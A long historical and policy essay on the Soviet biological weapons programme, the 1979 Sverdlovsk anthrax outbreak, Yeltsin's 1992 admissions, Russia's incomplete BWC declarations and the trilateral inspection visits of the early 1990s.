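# Yeltsin's 1992 admission of the Soviet biological weapons programme and Russia's incomplete disclosure

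## The Soviet programme and how outsiders learned of it

The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme from about 1928 until the country dissolved in December 1991. From 1975 the programme broke the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans such weapons, and Soviet governments denied that the programme existed. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted the breach in 1992, but Russia has never given a complete account. Outsiders have had to piece together the programme's history from other evidence, beginning with two defectors and an outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979.

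### What the treaty required

The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons. Under Article I of the BWC, members promise never to develop, make, store or acquire germs or toxins whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or any weapon or delivery equipment designed to use them in war. Article II, in the treaty text that Kenya's Ministry of Interior (2024) reproduces, gave members nine months from entry into force to destroy whatever they held or divert it to peaceful use.

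Under Article I, whether a laboratory's anthrax is lawful depends on how much there is and what it is for, because the article does not list specific microbes. Researchers need live anthrax bacteria to test an anthrax vaccine, for example, and the treaty allows this. The work is dual-use, meaning that the same equipment and skills serve peaceful and prohibited ends. An outsider who learns that an institute handles anthrax therefore still knows little about whether it complies with the treaty.

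The treaty also gave nobody the right to inspect. A British draft of 1969 had contained verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both from the final text, as the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg recounts in 2013 slides published by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty, it stated that it possessed no biological weapons and so had nothing to destroy under Article II. The Carter and Reagan administrations sent six or seven diplomatic protests about Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet foreign ministry replied that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente.

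### Two halves of one programme

The programme grew sharply just as the treaty came into being. In 1973 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev issued a secret decree that set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to bring genetic engineering into weapons work. According to *Russia Biological Overview*, a country profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Biopreparat also did real pharmaceutical research, which helped to hide its weapons work. Its main institutes were at Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad and Lyubuchany, and it had a large production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

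The Ministry of Defence ran the other half through a small group called the Fifteenth Directorate. It had institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk (now Sergiev Posad) and Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), and an open-air test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The ministry held the stockpiles, controlled the main peacetime production plants and was Biopreparat's only customer. A smaller branch under the Ministry of Agriculture worked on weapons against crops and livestock.

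NTI estimates that the programme employed around 65,000 people in total. Biopreparat had 30,000 to 40,000, including about 9,000 key scientists and engineers. Another 15,000 or so worked at a dozen or more military installations, and about 10,000 worked under the Ministry of Agriculture. NTI counts about 38 Biopreparat facilities in 1990, not all of them engaged in weapons work, while Leitenberg's CISSM slides list five main ones and 40 more.

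Outsiders reconstructed these figures, and the military ones are probably the least reliable. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviet documents remain classified, and that the officers who ran the programme have spoken of it only to deny it or its offensive purpose. Nearly everything known comes from former Biopreparat staff, who learned about the military side from army scientists they worked or socialised with. The papers of Vitaly Kataev, an aide to the Communist Party secretary for the defence industry, are a partial exception. Leitenberg draws on them, and they show that in November 1986 the Politburo discussed how to destroy the stockpiles before a future chemical weapons treaty brought inspectors into the country.

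Secrecy inside the institutes also limited what any one witness could know. Each Biopreparat institute had an "open legend" that it did civilian work and a "closed legend" that its secret work was defensive. Only people with a further level of clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At the Koltsovo institute, known as Vector, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance. Many more may have guessed. Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist, remarked that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

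### The two defectors

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of the Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. He knew his own institute's work thoroughly and could describe the wider Biopreparat network it served. His account persuaded the British and American governments that they had badly underestimated the programme, and in May 1990 they protested privately to Moscow.

Ken Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, saw more of the programme. According to his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he was first deputy chief of Biopreparat from 1988 to 1992, and it had "more than forty sites" in Russia and Kazakhstan. He had earlier run one of the largest production plants. He also took part in the deception, carrying the official reply to the 1990 protest to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who told him he knew none of it was true. Alibek left for the United States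 in 1992, and much of what is publicly known about the programme comes from his debriefing.

The two men were right in their central claim that Biopreparat was a cover for a large offensive programme. The best support for this is evidence that neither of them controlled. In a memorandum of May 1990, Lev Zaikov, the party secretary whom Kataev served, told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that by 1985 the Ministry of Defence had twelve biological "recipes" and the means to use them. Leitenberg warns that the memorandum itself contains some disinformation, but Zaikov had no reason to invent a programme when writing to Gorbachev. Yeltsin's admission and later visits by American and British experts also support the claim.

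Some of Alibek's other claims are less well supported. He has said that a Soviet biological attack on the Germans went wrong and caused an outbreak of tularemia, a bacterial disease, in the Red Army at Stalingrad in 1942. NTI notes that outside experts have challenged this, and Leitenberg calls the allegation spurious. Alibek also described work in 1988 on arming the SS-18, an intercontinental missile, with biological warheads. Leitenberg writes that this claim does not appear in Alibek's debriefings, that American intelligence does not believe the weapon existed, and that what development there was began in the 1970s and stalled.

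Both disputed claims concern matters outside Alibek's direct experience. The battle of Stalingrad took place decades before his career began, and the missiles belonged to the Ministry of Defence. This doesn't make him an unreliable witness on Biopreparat, but it is a reason to check whether each statement describes something he ran, saw or only heard about. Much of what he says about the military institutes is secondhand.

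### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million some 1,400 km east of Moscow. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a vague report of a germ accident that October, and early in 1980 it reported that an explosion at a secret military installation near the city had killed a thousand people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, shows that American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, the army's microbiology institute in the city, and of a visit by the defence minister.

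Soviet officials said that anthrax had broken out among livestock south of the city and that people had caught it by eating tainted meat or handling the animals. This was somewhat plausible, since the disease had been present in the region's animals since before 1917. Soviet physicians presented this account in the United States in 1988. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases. To explain why so many victims were men, the Soviet side suggested that the head of the household got the largest portion of meat.

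American intelligence agencies never accepted this. They thought a cloud of spores had killed the first victims and contaminated meat the later ones, because the deaths went on for nearly two months and they assumed inhaled anthrax acts within days. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing opponent of biological weapons, to examine the evidence, and he was sceptical. The intelligence rested mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies had also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons in Southeast Asia (the "yellow rain" affair), a charge that later proved unsubstantiated. In 1988 Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

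Meselson was wrong about the meat, but he had also been asking to visit Sverdlovsk. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology* lists a proposal for a visit in July 1983, a refusal in May 1986 and further letters. He received permission only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In May 1992 Yablokov (1992), Yeltsin's counsellor on ecology and health, wrote to the rector of the local university to introduce Meselson's team, which worked in the city that June and returned in August 1993.

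The KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues rebuilt the list of victims from other sources, which they describe in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). The most useful was a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on that list, and with nine survivors or their relatives, to find out where each patient had been in early April. The team also copied names from gravestones and obtained hospital lists, case histories of five survivors and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They removed three people whose re-examined tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, so the paper gives 66 deaths where other accounts give 68. Including 11 survivors,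 the total was 77 patients.

The autopsies were evidence against the official claim that contaminated meat caused the outbreak. Local pathologists had kept their material from 1979, and *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993) reported that all 42 bodies had damage typical of inhaled anthrax in the lymph nodes that drain the lungs. The nodes that drain the gut were inflamed in only nine. The gut wall had bled in 39 cases, which the pathologists attributed to infection spreading through the blood. Cited selectively, those gut lesions could have lent the official version some support.

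The team then identified the source by mapping the cases. It knew where 66 of the 77 patients lived and worked (66 is coincidentally also the number who died) and plotted where each had probably been in the daytime during the week of 2 April. It placed 57 of them in a narrow strip about 4 km long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three others lived in the strip. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away.

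The release can be dated to Monday 2 April from five patients' movements and wind records from the city's airport. The five lived and worked outside the strip, but had attended army reserve classes that began that day at Compound 32, next door to Compound 19. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day, and at no other time between the start of the classes and the first illness. For the rest of April it blew from that direction in fewer than 2% of readings. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after 2 April.

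If the spores were released on a single day, the deaths weeks later also had to be explained. Experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks, and by the 1994 dating of the release, the slowest fatal case took 43 days to develop. The intelligence agencies had been right about an airborne release, but they had not needed contaminated meat to explain the later deaths.

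Some Russian officials still disputed that a leak from the base had caused the outbreak. Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in the Ministry of Defence's biological directorate, argued in a 1998 interview that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the compensation list includes five residents of Compound 19. A better objection is that a leak should have caused far more cases close to the source than far away. Meselson and colleagues answer that a cloud widens as it drifts, reaching more people, and that they did not know exactly where people in the two compounds had been. They conducted no interviews inside Compound 19. They also could not explain why no victim was younger than 24.

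### What was the compound making?

In The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, Meselson called the findings "definitive proof" of where the spores came from, and an American diplomatic official said the treaty violation was still an open issue. Both were correct, because wind data and victims' addresses can show where a leak occurred but not the purpose of the work in the building. Officials at the institute said they had been developing a better vaccine, which Article I permits.

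The quantity of spores released might have helped outsiders tell whether the site was a weapons plant, since vaccine research needs little and a weapons plant makes a lot. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram escaped. The range was wide because the estimate depended on human susceptibility, for which the only good data were from monkeys, and two defensible sets of assumptions gave results that differed by a factor of 150. American military analysts thought even the upper figure was far too low. The Defense Intelligence Agency had given a figure of as much as 10 kg in 1986, and William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's numbers. The amount that escaped sets only a minimum for the amount on site, so even a small leak could have come from a large weapons plant.

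Later genetic work has not filled this gap in the evidence. *PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims* (Jackson, Hugh-Jones and colleagues, 1998) found at least four categories of anthrax strain in preserved tissue from 11 victims. Yevstigneyev cited this as proof that no single military release had taken place. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* (Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues, 2008) identified one dominant strain, from a group common in Europe and Asia. Okinaka and colleagues judged this consistent with Alibek's claim that the weapons strain came from a rodent caught in Kirov in the 1950s. This is weak corroboration, because a great many natural strains would have fitted the claim equally well.

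Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, recovered a nearly complete genome from two victims. It closely resembled wild strains and showed no sign of genetic engineering. They found no mixture of strains in the two samples but could not rule it out in the outbreak as a whole. The lack of engineering does not favour the vaccine story, because every agent the Soviet Union stockpiled was unmodified, according to Leitenberg's CISSM slides.

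The evidence that Compound 19 was a weapons plant is therefore mainly testimony. Alibek said that it produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and others from the programme traced the leak to a filter that maintenance staff had failed to replace. But Alibek had worked for Biopreparat, and the compound belonged to the army, so confirmation from inside would have to come from the Russian state.

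## What Russia admitted and what it left out

Yeltsin provided that confirmation piecemeal in the first half of 1992. He told some of it privately to other leaders and some of it to a newspaper, and he signed a law and a decree that covered other parts. Later writers have often conflated these statements and documents, although each contained a different admission and some are much better documented than others.

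### Yeltsin's statements in order

Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the outbreak. Late in 1991 a member of the Russian parliament wrote to him, in a letter titled *A Deputy's Request*, that he surely knew 70 people had died because of a leak of bacteriological weapons from the army compound. The deputy complained that the military still denied it and asked for an official investigation. Yeltsin passed the letter to an adviser with a note that the case needed investigating. Over the next few months Yeltsin made or signed five statements.

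| Date in 1992 | Setting | What Yeltsin conceded or ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Private talk with US President George H. W. Bush | The Soviet Union broke the BWC, and an accident at a weapons installation caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak |
| 4 April | Law | Better pensions for the families of people who died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk in 1979 |
| 11 April | Presidential decree | A ban on offensive work and a promise to keep to the BWC |
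| 30 April | Remark in a newspaper article | Experts had hidden two anthrax test sites from him |
| 27 May | Newspaper interview | The KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak, and the work later went on elsewhere |

The February admission is the hardest to check. Wampler and Blanton describe it, but for the history of the outbreak they relied mainly on *Germs*, a 2001 book by three journalists. Yeltsin confirmed part of it in the May interview, saying he had told Bush, the British prime minister John Major and the French president François Mitterrand that the programme was under way. The public tone on the day of the February admission was warm, and Bush told reporters that the new relationship was "based on trust" (*The President's News Conference With President Boris Yeltsin of Russia*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1992).

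The pension law contains the smallest admission. Its title refers to citizens who died of "Siberian ulcer", the Russian name for anthrax, but doesn't say what caused the disease, so a government that still blamed tainted meat could have passed it. The law also seems to have had little effect. In June, the U.S. Embassy Moscow cable *Visit of Matthew Meselson to Study the Causes and Characteristics* (1992) noted that families had expected payment by 1 May and had received nothing. Nine years later, Wampler and Blanton wrote that the survivors had apparently never received the pension increase.

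The decree of 11 April went further, because banning the work implied that it was still going on. But the decree did not describe the programme.

Yeltsin's remark "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush" has been misdated. Wampler and Blanton place it in the interview of 27 May, but their footnote cites an article of 30 April in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, in an American translation dated 5 May, so the remark cannot come from the later interview. *Genetic-Engineering Project for Obtaining Bacteriological Weapons Recalled* (Umnov 1992), an American government abstract of the April article, reports that the newspaper had been following up readers' letters about the test island in the Aral Sea and that the military refused to answer its questions.

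The subject of that remark matters more than its correct date. Yeltsin was talking about two sites where, he said, people were contaminating land with anthrax and watching the wild animals that wandered in. He used the present tense, so his claim was about 1992 and not about Sverdlovsk, which he discussed publicly only in the May interview. Other accounts are less accurate. The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak* dates the admission to a 1993 speech and says Yeltsin confessed to chemical weapons.

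A head of state who admits that his country broke a treaty is usually credible on that point, because the admission does the country some harm. Yeltsin's account of his own part needs more caution. He had to explain thirteen years of silence, and he told the newspaper that nobody had asked him about it, although the deputy had asked him in writing a few months before. He was repeating what the KGB had told him about the cause of the outbreak, so his account adds little to the field evidence.

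Yeltsin is more useful on what Compound 19 was making, which the field evidence could not settle. In the interview he said that Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had telephoned the defence minister and ordered "these production facilities" scrapped. Yeltsin believed that this had happened, but the military had moved the laboratories to another region and carried on. This roughly fits Wampler and Blanton's account of Stepnogorsk, the plant in Kazakhstan that took over anthrax production after the accident. The interview is probably the closest thing to an official statement that the compound was a factory, but it is one politician's memory of a conversation at least a decade earlier.

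### How far the president's orders reached

Yeltsin told *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that he had set up a special committee and that experts had then flown out and stopped the work. But according to NTI, many of the military officers who had run the Soviet programme took control of both Russia's biodefence programme and the commission that was supposed to oversee disarmament. These officers wanted the programme to survive and had been shielding it from scrutiny since the British and Americans began to press Gorbachev.

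Meselson's team met official resistance in Sverdlovsk two months after the decree. Yablokov, Yeltsin's counsellor, had at first told Meselson there was no point in disturbing the "skeletons in the closet". The U.S. Embassy in Moscow reported that the city received the visitors warmly, but that by the end of their stay officials were refusing appointments and cancelling follow-up meetings. Someone "forcefully" stopped them from travelling to a district where they had heard that animals had died. They met no military officials. General Anatoliy Kharechko, who then headed Compound 19, wrote to Meselson that Moscow had not given him permission to take part, and suggested a conference instead.

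The Spectator (1993) reported in January that the military showed signs of disobeying Yeltsin's ban and that tracking the weapons was among the highest priorities of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. The magazine had interviewed Pasechnik, but he had left in 1989 and could not have known at first hand whether the military was obeying the ban. Alibek, who left in 1992, was better placed to know, and he told his American debriefers that the new Russian state was keeping parts of the old programme going.

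Yeltsin may have been unable to enforce his order, or he may not have tried very hard because he wanted the army's goodwill for other purposes. The evidence fits either reading. The difference was perhaps not so important for anyone judging Russia's formal declarations, since in both cases the information had to come from the institutions with the most to hide.

### The 1992 declaration

Form F was the proper place for a full account. It is part of the confidence-building measures, the yearly reports that BWC members began exchanging in 1987. Members added the form in 1991 so that states could declare their past offensive and defensive biological research since 1946. States have made a political commitment to fill it in but are not legally required to.

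Russia's first Form F, submitted in 1992, acknowledged a past offensive programme. The American and British governments did not accept it as complete, and in the joint statement of September 1992 Russia agreed to clarify it. The officers who controlled both biodefence and the disarmament commission probably supplied most of the form's contents, since they held the files.

David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the trilateral visits, thought the form itself covered too little. It covers only research and development, so a government could complete it truthfully without mentioning its production plants, stockpiles or plans for using the weapons. In the Soviet case, the form would leave out most of what the Ministry of Defence did, as well as the programme's first eighteen years, which fall before 1946. A reader of the completed form could not tell how large the programme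 had been, what it had achieved or what still had to be destroyed.

Kelly wanted a complete account instead, preferably in writing. He thought governments should give it in confidence, so that they could include details that would be dangerous to publish. The three governments tried this at a meeting in London in April 1994, where the Americans and the British presented confidential accounts of their own former weapons programmes and the Russians presented nothing. The Russians gave a presentation in Moscow that October, but it fell well short of what the other two had expected. By late 1995 the list of unresolved questions had grown to include sites that were active before 1975. A better form would have made the gaps easier to see, but it probably wouldn't have produced the missing information.

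A partial declaration is hard to interpret because a government might file one either out of shame over a programme it had closed or to hide the parts it had kept. The declaration does establish the programme's minimum extent, since a state has little reason to invent an illegal programme of its own, but it gives almost no indication of how much more there might have been.

### What Washington alleges now

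The U.S. government has since concluded that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating Articles I and II of the BWC. This finding appears in the State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), published that April and covering 2024. The department states that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and has developed it further. The law requires such a report every year, but no 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

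The department reserves "violation" for cases where it has reached a firm conclusion, and uses "compliance concern" where the facts or the law are still uncertain. It defines a biological warfare programme broadly, as any effort, approved by a country's leaders, to acquire, develop, modify, produce or retain agents for possible use as weapons. Russia could therefore have a programme in this sense without a stockpile. The department also asserts that Russia can produce and deploy such agents.

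Three of the complaints are about disclosure. Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about biodefence research in its yearly returns. Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the old Soviet programme. And Russia has given no evidence that it ended the key activities or dismantled the programme, while the important military sites remain closed to outsiders. The secrecy law seems the most telling, because an empty return might reflect neglect, but a government has to choose deliberately to criminalise disclosures about a programme that it says ended decades ago.

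A fourth complaint is more doubtful as it stands. The department writes that Russia has never revealed in its returns the existence of any of its Ministry of Defence sites, or any testing there. The department cites no particular year or form, though it ought to be easy to check whether a return lists the institutes at Sergiev Posad, Kirov and Yekaterinburg. The phrase "nothing new to declare" doesn't settle the question, because its meaning depends on what Russia had declared before. Until someone checks the claim against all the returns, it is better treated as an allegation. Even if it is correct, it concerns only the returns, and Russian officers have talked about the Yekaterinburg institute in the press.

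The unclassified report contains little of the evidence for its main finding. It names one military institute, at Sergiev Posad, where renovation continued in 2024, but no agent, weapon or production line in the present programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* had similarly faulted the 2020 edition as a whole for "offering little evidence". One passage in the later report describes the military sites as closed "nearly 30 years after Yeltsin's decree", although 33 years had passed by April 2025. The department had presumably reused the wording from an older edition.

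The finding against Russia presumably draws on intelligence as well as on Russia's silence and the missing proof of destruction, since similar gaps were evidently not enough for a finding of violation against China. The department believes that China also had an offensive programme, which China has never disclosed in its returns, and it has seen no proof of destruction. Yet the report concludes only that the department lacks the information to decide whether China has met Article II. The department says that some of its findings appear only in secret annexes. Readers without access to them have to decide how far to trust the agencies, which were right on the main point about Sverdlovsk but had a poor record on yellow rain.

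In 2024 the American and Russian governments held no discussions about Russia's compliance with the BWC. The United States instead imposed sanctions that year on three Russian government bodies that it associated with chemical and biological weapons, and on four companies that supported such bodies.

### Denials and counter-charges

Russia officially says it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work on them. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Valery Nesterushkin, said in February 1998 that the country was "strictly" meeting all its obligations, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. This is compatible with what Yeltsin said if the 1992 ban worked, but what military officers have said about 1979 contradicts him.

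General Yevstigneyev's 1998 interview is the fullest example. Yeltsin was still president, yet Yevstigneyev said that in 1979 the institute had held only a few ampoules of anthrax, in a refrigerator, for testing vaccines. He proposed that spores from infected cattle carcasses had escaped through the chimney of a brick factory. He also said he had run a computer analysis of three explanations (a leak from the institute, a natural epidemic, and sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute) and that sabotage had scored highest.

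In the same interview, General Yevstigneyev argued that the site was harmless but admitted that a workshop there had built copies of small American bombs. He had been asked about a worker who described a section for making biological munitions. He said the army had taken munitions to the Aral Sea island and studied the clouds they made. He called this work defensive, arguing that the army had to learn what an attack would look like, and said it had ended well before 1979. An outsider can't easily refute the claim that it was defensive, because the same test can help a defender or an attacker.

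Three years later, Petrov, Supotnitskiy and Ve (2001) set out a longer version of the sabotage theory in *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals*, blaming the deaths on anthrax strains from South Africa and North America. The later genetic studies pointed to a common Eurasian type, which makes this unlikely. According to The National Interest, some Russian officials still give the oldest explanation, that tainted meat caused the outbreak. The army was not responsible under any of the three explanations, whether tainted meat, a factory chimney or foreign sabotage.

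Russia has made accusations of its own, mostly about laboratories in Ukraine that received American money. In June 2026 Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, commander of Russia's radiation, chemical and biological defence troops, said that newly declassified American documents supported them. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reported that he cited an investigation that the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had announced in May. The investigation concerned funding for 120 laboratories abroad, more than 40 of them in Ukraine. He also cited a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax, tularemia, Marburg fever and Ebola. The Russian ministry said that the American government had concealed information about the laboratories and called the documents further evidence that Ukraine had violated the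 BWC.

The documents, as Rtishchev described them, do not support that conclusion. Public health laboratories also study these diseases, and a list of germs does not show how much of each was held or why. Concealment, if it happened, would be a fair reason for suspicion, and the U.S. State Department relies on Russian concealment as evidence in much the same way. But the two cases differ a good deal, because Russia inherited a weapons programme that its president admitted to, and Rtishchev cited no comparable admission about Ukraine.

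On 23 September 2026 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the military-biological activity of "a number of countries" raised questions. He added that measures to strengthen the BWC and bring in more members were more relevant than ever, according to *Лавров* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. Russia could help strengthen the BWC without waiting for a new agreement by filing a complete Form F.

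Two weeks later Russia was in another dispute over disclosure. A worker at a plague research centre in Siberia had died, and Russian officials gave conflicting accounts of the death, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). The State Department formally requested more information (Knox, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*, 2026). Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, says Moscow had told the Americans very little. Foreign governments had some historical reason to be curious, since the Soviet anti-plague institutes all did some biodefence work and, by some reports, a few supplied material to the weapons programme. Nothing made public connects this death with weapons, and the American warning to Moscow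 cited Russia's international health obligations.

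## What visits and satellite images have shown

American and British teams visited Biopreparat institutes in January 1991 and four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. Soviet and Russian teams inspected sites in the United States and Britain in return. None of these visits reached Russia's military sites, which outsiders now follow mainly through satellite images, official publicity and staff records.

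The teams' reports remain classified. A defence minister told the British parliament that the three governments could exchange such information only in confidence (Hansard, 1994). The fullest public account is therefore Kelly's, but he was a participant and advised the British government, so he was partly judging his own side's work.

| Date | Visitors | Places |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Biopreparat institutes at Lyubuchany, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad |
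| December 1991 | Soviet | Three US sites with a past in the American weapons programme, and a vaccine contractor |
| November 1992 | American and British observers | Russian inquiry at the St Petersburg (formerly Leningrad) institute |
| October 1993 | American and British | Pokrov and Berdsk |
| January 1994 | American and British | Omutninsk, and Obolensk again |
| February–March 1994 | Russian | Two Pfizer sites, Plum Island and Evans Medical |

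### The first visits

Gorbachev invited the Americans and the British to visit Biopreparat sites in 1990. Diplomats then had to agree on how long each visit would last, what the visitors could record and where each site began and ended. Kelly thought these talks gave the Soviet side time to clean up the institutes and prepare cover stories. The visitors chose four institutes that Pasechnik had known well, so they had a fairly detailed idea of what ought to be there.

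At Obolensk the hosts refused to open the plague laboratories and some test chambers, citing quarantine. At Koltsovo technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad the hosts passed off test chambers as agricultural equipment and misdescribed the research on plague. Alibek, who was on the Soviet side, later confirmed the deception.

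The contradiction at Koltsovo was probably more useful evidence than any of the equipment. A host can claim a peaceful use for almost any test chamber, but staff who disagree about whether their institute works on smallpox can't all be telling the truth. The visitors had little chance to pursue such leads because they could not work through documents, the hosts disputed sampling, and time was short.

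Gorbachev's invitation had set no conditions, but by late 1990 Soviet officials expected visits to American sites in return. In December 1991 their team saw derelict filling lines and old storage bunkers from the programme that President Nixon had renounced in 1969. Soviet officials then claimed that the United States had kept a mothballed capability. The claim was weak, because the decay suggested that the facilities were not ready for use, but it gave Moscow a counter-accusation.

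### The joint statement of September 1992

Kelly thought the exercise would have collapsed without a formal agreement. Senior officials of the three governments met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September 1992 and issued a joint statement on 14 September. The statement, as given in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), treats civilian and military sites very differently.

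Russia agreed to visits to "any non-military biological site at any time", with unrestricted access, sampling, staff interviews, and audio and video recording. The only condition was that visitors respect commercial secrets. After the initial visits to Russia, the Americans and the British would open their own comparable sites on the same terms.

For the military half of the programme, which held the stockpiles, the three governments agreed only to create working groups to "address" visits on a reciprocal basis. The statement described the same generous access, subject to the protection of confidential information, but set no date and named no site.

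The Russians also reported that they had halved the staff of their military biological programmes and cut research funding by 30%. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, notes that Yeltsin and his military adviser had promised in February to cut the budget to zero. The remaining money could have paid for lawful defensive work, but the other two governments could not check this without access to the military sites.

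### What the teams found in Russia

The St Petersburg inquiry came first. Yeltsin ordered it after new reports from a defector led the British and American governments to protest in August 1992. A commission of senior Russian academics met for four days in November, but according to Kelly, the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russians looked on. The commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper at the time. The observers left frustrated by the superficial inquiry and by the work still under way at the institute.

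The visiting teams found signs of activity since 1975 at a veterinary virus institute in Pokrov and chemical plants in Berdsk and Omutninsk. The signs included large production areas in hardened buildings, test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. Some areas had much stricter containment than the current work required.

This is probably the best published physical evidence about the programme, because a civilian manufacturer has little use for a hardened plant with room to fill weapons. Leitenberg recounts that the Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* had already pointed to two of the sites in April 1992, when it described idle workshops at Berdsk and Omutninsk that Biopreparat kept so that it could start production quickly. The buildings showed what the Soviet Union had prepared to do, but not whether anyone in Moscow still meant to use them.

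### How the rules narrowed the visits

Site boundaries perhaps limited the visits most. Each round allowed four sites, and Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors also wanted to see. Because sites were defined legally rather than geographically, the teams could not fully explore the adjoining premises. The Russians offered access to a neighbour only if the visitors gave up another site. At Pokrov, they denied that the institute was connected to an associated research institute.

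Leitenberg quotes a *Sunday Times* report of March 1994 in which a recent defector from Biopreparat said that every opened facility had a convincing cover story, and that the secret work went on in parts the visitors never saw. This is a newspaper's version of what one man told British intelligence, so it needs some caution, but the boundary rule would have made such concealment easy.

The promise of unrestricted access lasted about eight months. By 12 May 1993 negotiators had completed an agreement on commercial secrets that limited sampling and recording and introduced managed access, under which a host may shield a room or a document but should try to answer the visitors' questions another way.

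Kelly thought managed access failed in Russia because it needs a high level of cooperation. Visitors can accept that a machine is covered if they believe the host's other answers. After the false explanations of 1991, the Americans and the British had good reason to see each covered object as another sign of concealment, even when the Russians had an innocent reason for covering it.

Short notice of visits was of limited use. The rule was 24 hours, though because of transport difficulties the visitors sometimes announced a Monday visit on the Friday before. Kelly found that the Russian government sites had clearly prepared. Private companies in the United States had less opportunity to prepare, so the rule affected them more, although they were under the least suspicion.

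In 1994 negotiators discussed "rules of the road" for visits to military sites. These limited each visit to two days and required both sides to agree on its objectives. The Russian visits to Western sites that year had each taken three or four days, going by the dates in a 1999 ministerial answer in Hansard, though those dates may include travel. No team visited a military site under the new rules.

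### Pfizer and the cost of reciprocity

In February and March 1994 Russian teams visited Pfizer sites at Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut, the US government's animal disease centre on Plum Island, and Evans Medical in Liverpool. The United States had built a plant at Vigo at the end of the Second World War to produce anthrax and fill weapons. The remains plainly dated from the 1940s. Pfizer feared for its commercial secrets at both its sites and let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened.

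The visit to Evans Medical went better. The Russians suspected the company of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War of 1990–91. With help from government advisers, the company handled the requests for access easily and, in Kelly's judgement, showed that it had never done prohibited work. The visit suggests that managed access can work when the host wants to satisfy the visitors.

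The accusations continued despite the innocent answers. In April 1994 the state broadcaster Radio Moscow reported that Pfizer was "producing biological weapons". Leitenberg writes that Russian diplomats expanded the charge in 1995, claiming that American drug companies were holding production capacity in reserve for the government. The diplomats gave this as their reason for delaying access to the military sites.

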